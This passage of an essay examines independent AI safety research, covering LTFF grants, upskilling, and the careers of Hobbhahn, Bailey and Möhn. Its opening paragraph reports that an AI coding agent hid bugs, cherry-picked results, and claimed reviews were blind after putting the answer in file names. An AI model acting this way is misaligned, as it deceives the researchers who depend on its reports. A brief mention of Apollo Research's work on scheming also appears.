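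But an agent's mistakes can be hard to spot. Kane, who used Anthropic's Claude in early 2026, found that it wrote working code very quickly but also hid bugs, cherry-picked results and dismissed negative evidence as noise. Kane sometimes asked Claude to set up a blind review, in which other agents guessed what behaviour a dataset showed. Claude would often put the behaviour's name in the file name and then report that the review had been blind. Kane could manage two serious experiments at once, but when Kane tried supervising four, all of them had critical logical flaws. Kane expected these details to become outdated quickly, and newer models may well do better, but someone working alone has no colleague to catch what they miss.

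Agents also lack access to other researchers' unpublished work. Kane avoided two dead ends because other MATS fellows mentioned over dinner that people were already working on the same ideas. Tan now worries less about such overlap, since the other group may never finish and people learn from doing the work anyway. That is a good argument for someone upskilling, but a weaker one for someone who needs a new result to get their next grant.

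Experiments still cost money. Kane had assumed a normal salary would cover them, but now thinks serious work needs funding. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing, or $12,000 over the programme, and Kane and a teammate asked for $3,000 more. The $12,000 is about a third of the average LTFF grant around the time of Hobbhahn's post.

How much work to hand over to AI depends on the goal. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers to use AI for all their code in a 30-hour project, because they don't have time to learn everything else they would need. But a graduate who replicates a paper to learn how the method works may lose much of the benefit if an agent does the replication.

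Tan's way of working also partly reconciles planned write-ups with exploration. Each experiment ends in a short, self-contained write-up of one main result and its limitations, and Tan later combines these into larger projects. The researcher has to finish something every few days without having to choose a question for the next six months.

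## How was the post received, and how did people on this path fare?

The post got a small, friendly reception. It received 56 points and five comments on LessWrong, and 66 points and three comments on the EA Forum. Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), published ten months later, received 117 points on the EA Forum. No commenter on either site disputed the post's argument. Two of the LessWrong comments were about a dead link to a Slack group, which Hobbhahn fixed.

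Jozdien, a LessWrong commenter, agreed that upskilling is sometimes the better path. When first taking alignment seriously, Jozdien wanted to produce something entirely original, but didn't know the field well enough to tell what was new or which parts would be hard. The attempt had some value, because Jozdien only started thinking about the hard part of the problem afterwards. But it was also discouraging, and Jozdien put off doing more for a long time. Hobbhahn worried about this kind of bad experience, which here seems to have come from attempting research too early.

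On the EA Forum, Emrik liked that independent researchers can change projects without justifying themselves to anyone, which lets them try more projects and makes them more likely to find one worth their time. Emrik added that someone living on savings can switch at will, but someone who has promised a funder a particular project may not be able to.

Steven Byrnes, who commented on the post, had gone independent to avoid moving to another city. Roman Leventov thought the advice was good but wanted Hobbhahn to mention earlier advice, such as John Wentworth's. For people who are upskilling, Leventov recommended distillation, which means summarising and explaining existing work and connecting it to other ideas. Leventov thinks people retain almost nothing of what they read unless they write about it. Leventov also listed reading for people who can't pick up research habits from colleagues, including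 Richard Hamming's *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*. The criticism seems fair, since Hobbhahn says much more about finding other people than about learning how to do research without them.

Only one commenter, Jason Chow, described a plan to use the advice. In October 2023, Chow had just started a project with an "absolutely massive" scope, expected to burn out without narrowing it, and decided to begin with a proposal. Chow didn't post an update.

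### Does secrecy make independent work ineffective?

LessWrong lists three later posts that link to Hobbhahn's. One is about open-science research groups on Discord. Another is a guide to doing a PhD in AI safety, whose writer collected advice from many sources, mostly without saying which came from where, so it's hard to tell how much came from Hobbhahn. The third and highest-scoring is a question that Leventov asked in January 2023, *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?*

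Leventov worried that AI research was becoming private. OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, had kept its research private by default for more than four years. Independent researchers might therefore spend months on problems that people inside these organisations had already solved or knew to be unimportant. Leventov concluded that without access to private research, the work that safety researchers could safely do was mostly ineffective.

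As a remedy, he proposed a private research space run by one safety lab or, preferably, several. Outside researchers would sign confidentiality agreements and accept limits on publishing. In return, they would see the labs' private work without becoming employees or receiving a salary. Leventov noted that few people might join, since academics want to publish and some people choose independence because they are less committed or less able. He also noted that the extra risk of leaks might outweigh the value of participants' work. One commenter doubted that such coordination would happen, and pointed to the lack of progress in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

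If Leventov is right, Hobbhahn's advice to get early feedback from a senior researcher is less useful, because the people who know most may not be free to share what they know. But Leventov supports the strong conclusion "mostly ineffective" with an argument about incentives rather than examples of wasted projects. Researchers who keep their work secret can also still say whether a topic matters to them, which is most of what Hobbhahn wants people to ask.

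### What happened to 23 earlier grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to find out what earlier LTFF grantees had done with their money. Sempere reviewed 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

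| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants did at least as well as expected, six fell short, and Sempere couldn't judge the other six. The success rate is between 48%, if all six unknown grants failed, and 74%, if they all succeeded. The unknown grants were larger, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000 for the rest, so the range is wider when measured by money, at 41% to 76%. Sempere gives the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is below both ranges.

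Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and contacted very few people, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. At first Sempere assumed that grantees with no visible output had failed, but after following up on some of them, found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

"Successful" here means a grant achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan changed. A modest project could therefore beat expectations and still matter less than an ambitious one that fell short. One reader pointed out that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the total benefit. Sempere found the result intuitively disappointing, but another reader thought so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk.

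Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private because public verdicts, especially wrong ones, could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. The two published examples aren't research projects. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, which Sempere rated as more successful than expected. A $50,000 grant kept a community centre in Moscow open until 2020, after which the centre supported itself. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

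In the comments, Sempere said that most individuals pursuing a research direction had done visibly well, and that the others seemed to have had vaguer plans. This appears to support Hobbhahn's advice to write a plan. But Sempere had seen only the fund's published descriptions of the grants, not the applications, and he acknowledged that he may have judged a plan as vague because the project had failed. Some people with loosely defined directions had also done well.

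Past experience is a more convincing predictor, since a researcher's record exists before the grant and is harder to reinterpret afterwards. Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This suggests that people can start by working for free, show that they can do the work, and later get paid for it. That path fits Hobbhahn's route into grants, though it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

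The review is less informative about people who mainly want to learn, because only one of the grants was for upskilling. By 2022 such grants were common. The fund had also grown a lot, and in 2021 readers of Sempere's review already doubted that results from 2018 still applied to it.

### Jay Bailey's upskilling grant

Jay Bailey had a computer science degree from a little-known university, three and a half years' experience as a software engineer, and almost no background in machine learning. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, written in late 2022, Bailey describes asking the LTFF for 50%, 75% or 100% of a contractor's salary and receiving 75%, plus money for tutoring and computing.

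Bailey had planned to take a full linear algebra course before starting on PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field, and people at labs where Bailey wanted to work told Bailey early on that this was unnecessary. Tutors helped with mathematics and reinforcement learning. Bailey had hoped for 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, but still reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms and built a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, from scratch.

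The plan had also left time for a subfield that Bailey would choose later. After a couple of months, Bailey saw that language models were becoming more important and used the freedom that Emrik described to switch to transformers. Bailey then got into MATS, and thinks this probably wouldn't have happened without the switch.

Bailey's first post makes a strong case for upskilling grants, but the sequel, about the following year, is much less flattering. Getting into MATS had become the goal, so Bailey had applied to many mentors without a clear idea of what to work on. Bailey had little to show for the programme, partly because the projects weren't ready at the start and partly because Bailey spent time on advanced mathematics instead of engineering.

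Bailey also turned away from evaluations, which test what AI models can do, without knowing that one of the MATS mentors was working on evaluations of GPT-4. Knowing that at least one lab took this work seriously could have changed the decision considerably. Leventov worried about this kind of missing information, though Bailey thinks talking to the mentors beforehand might have helped.

Next, Bailey tried interpretability, struggled in a two-week research sprint and gave up on it. By then, Bailey had accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project with Joseph Bloom, whose LTFF grant was for the same line of work. Having a funder and a collaborator made it harder to change direction. The two eventually found a good arrangement, in which Bailey took over engineering tasks so that Bloom had more time for research.

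Bailey explains this with an economic argument. Suppose Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research but only twice as productive at engineering. A week of Bailey's engineering saves Bloom half a week, which is enough time for Bloom to do research that would take Bailey two and a half weeks. So Bailey contributes more by doing engineering than by doing research.

At the end of 2023, Bailey got a job at the UK government's AI safety task force, working on evaluations after all. Bailey had planned to leave the field if no job came up and two funding applications failed. The upskilling grant probably helped, mainly by keeping Bailey in the field long enough to discover which work suited an experienced engineer.

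### Richard Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn had a similar background but fared worse. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020) describes his four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan, with a bachelor's degree in computer science and good software skills. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded nine months of this work. Möhn then applied to the LTFF and another EA fund for more money, but both rejected him.

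Möhn's projects included experiments on interrupting reinforcement learning systems, an implementation of a planning algorithm meant to impress a potential employer, and several programs related to Christiano's ideas about breaking hard questions into easier ones. During the last of these, Möhn studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. The results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to continue the funding, and Möhn hadn't built strong enough relationships with people who could have persuaded other funders.

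Living in Kagoshima made this worse. Byrnes had become independent to stay in one place, but staying kept Möhn from meeting other researchers, and Möhn couldn't move for family reasons. AI Safety Camp accepted Möhn for its 2020 programme in Toronto and chose Möhn's proposal for one of its teams, but Möhn couldn't find the money to live on during the camp, from March to May.

Möhn's explanation of what went wrong changed over time. In March 2020, the biggest mistake seemed to Möhn to be trying to produce results and get hired from the start, instead of spending two years on the basics. This is close to Jozdien's experience. By December, Möhn thought that projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, so that each built on the last. In May 2021, Möhn added that staying in one area would also have helped to build relationships. The first explanation is a reason to build skills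 before doing research, while the later ones are reasons to do research but change areas less often.

Möhn doesn't regard the four years as wasted, and later coordinated applications for another AI Safety Camp. But Möhn had come to prefer software development, partly because it's clear when software works. Möhn always had doubts about whether the research was useful, and thought more feedback could have reduced them.

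### Hobbhahn's later career and advice

Hobbhahn also had trouble getting a job. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, from November 2023, he writes that he applied for several full-time AI safety positions in 2022. He had expected it to be easy, since he was doing a PhD in machine learning and the field supposedly needed people. He doesn't mention this in the independent research post, where he lists a shortage of positions as one reason to work alone.

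Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research in May 2023, about six months after the post. Apollo studies scheming, which is when AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He says he started it because nobody was working on exactly what he found most important. In the post, he had suggested that an independent researcher with a neglected agenda might eventually build an organisation around it.

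Apollo Research has done well. It tests models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Marius Hobbhahn*. It became a public benefit corporation in 2026, and in a post that September it described the testimony that Hobbhahn, its chief executive, gave to the US Senate. Hobbhahn has also mentored for MATS, one of the programmes he recommended.

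The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists several papers and the founding of Apollo as outcomes of Hobbhahn's first LTFF grant. The grant may well have helped, but it was a small part of his support, which was more than most independent researchers have. He also had his PhD position and a second grant, and his CV lists a part-time research job at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, from June 2022 to April 2023. He took part in MATS too, and says he benefited a lot from it even though he had already done independent research.

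Hobbhahn's later advice is less favourable to working alone. He says projects are much harder without mentors or collaborators, and strongly recommends applying to programmes. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he calls independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people and a "band-aid" for a much bigger problem. He says people with families or established careers rarely want to take the risk, and he has the impression that women are less willing to than men. He also thinks most people are more productive in a team and enjoy it more.

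Hobbhahn had just founded an organisation and admits that this biases him. He had already warned in 2022 against treating independent research as the answer to every shortage of jobs, so this is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. He still sees a use for independent funding, and suggests that two to five people use it to try working together for half a year before they commit to starting an organisation.

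Hobbhahn is still just as keen on producing visible evidence of skill. He compares two job applicants with similar backgrounds, one of whom has spent three months on a relevant project and published the code and a report. That work makes a huge difference to an employer because it shows what the applicant can do and whether they finish things. When organisations approached him about work, they almost always mentioned one of his public posts.

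### Why the accounts can't settle it

Hobbhahn's post can't have influenced how Bailey and Möhn started out, because Möhn had left the field by 2020 and Bailey's grant began a few months before the post appeared. At most, their experiences show whether Hobbhahn's recommendations seem to help. Bailey got early feedback and did fairly well, and Möhn thought more feedback would have helped. But Bailey also had tutors and could join MATS, which didn't exist during Möhn's attempt. The UK task force that hired Bailey was also new in 2023. Their outcomes could easily differ because of timing.

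People who seek feedback and make good plans may be people who would do well anyway. We also hear only from those who choose to write about their experience. Bailey published the sequel partly to counter this, because readers mostly see the field's more impressive work and get a distorted idea of what is typical.

Better evidence would have to cover everyone who received a grant, including those who left the field quietly. When Bergal and colleagues' report came out in 2023, a reader asked what fraction of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. The LTFF replied that it was planning retrospective evaluations that would look at these grants in particular, mostly with outside groups to reduce bias. It hoped to have data to share within a few months. Its own brief checks had suggested that the grants were often pretty useful.

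The fund doesn't seem to have published such an evaluation before it closed in August 2026, and *Closing the LTFF* doesn't mention one. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page that it evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations. But it assessed the fund as a grantmaker and didn't study what became of people who had received upskilling grants.

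The closest evidence on how people on this path fared is an EA Forum comment by someone who spent less than 20 minutes looking up about 18 people with early-career grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. At least 14 were doing clearly relevant work, and the commenter couldn't quickly tell what the other four were doing. That is at least 78%, close to the 80% of pre-2025 alumni who MATS says went on to work on AI safety. But the commenter doesn't say how they chose the 18. Another reader pointed out that grantees are among the most persistent and accomplished applicants, so many might have found relevant work without a grant.

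The LTFF could have tested this, because it rated applications numerically and funded those above a bar. It could have compared applicants just above and just below the bar a few years later to estimate roughly how much the grants helped. To test Hobbhahn's advice as well, the fund would have needed to record which grantees had a written plan, regular feedback or a collaborator. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the LTFF's successor, including assessments of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. It will take a few more years to see how the people it funds fare.
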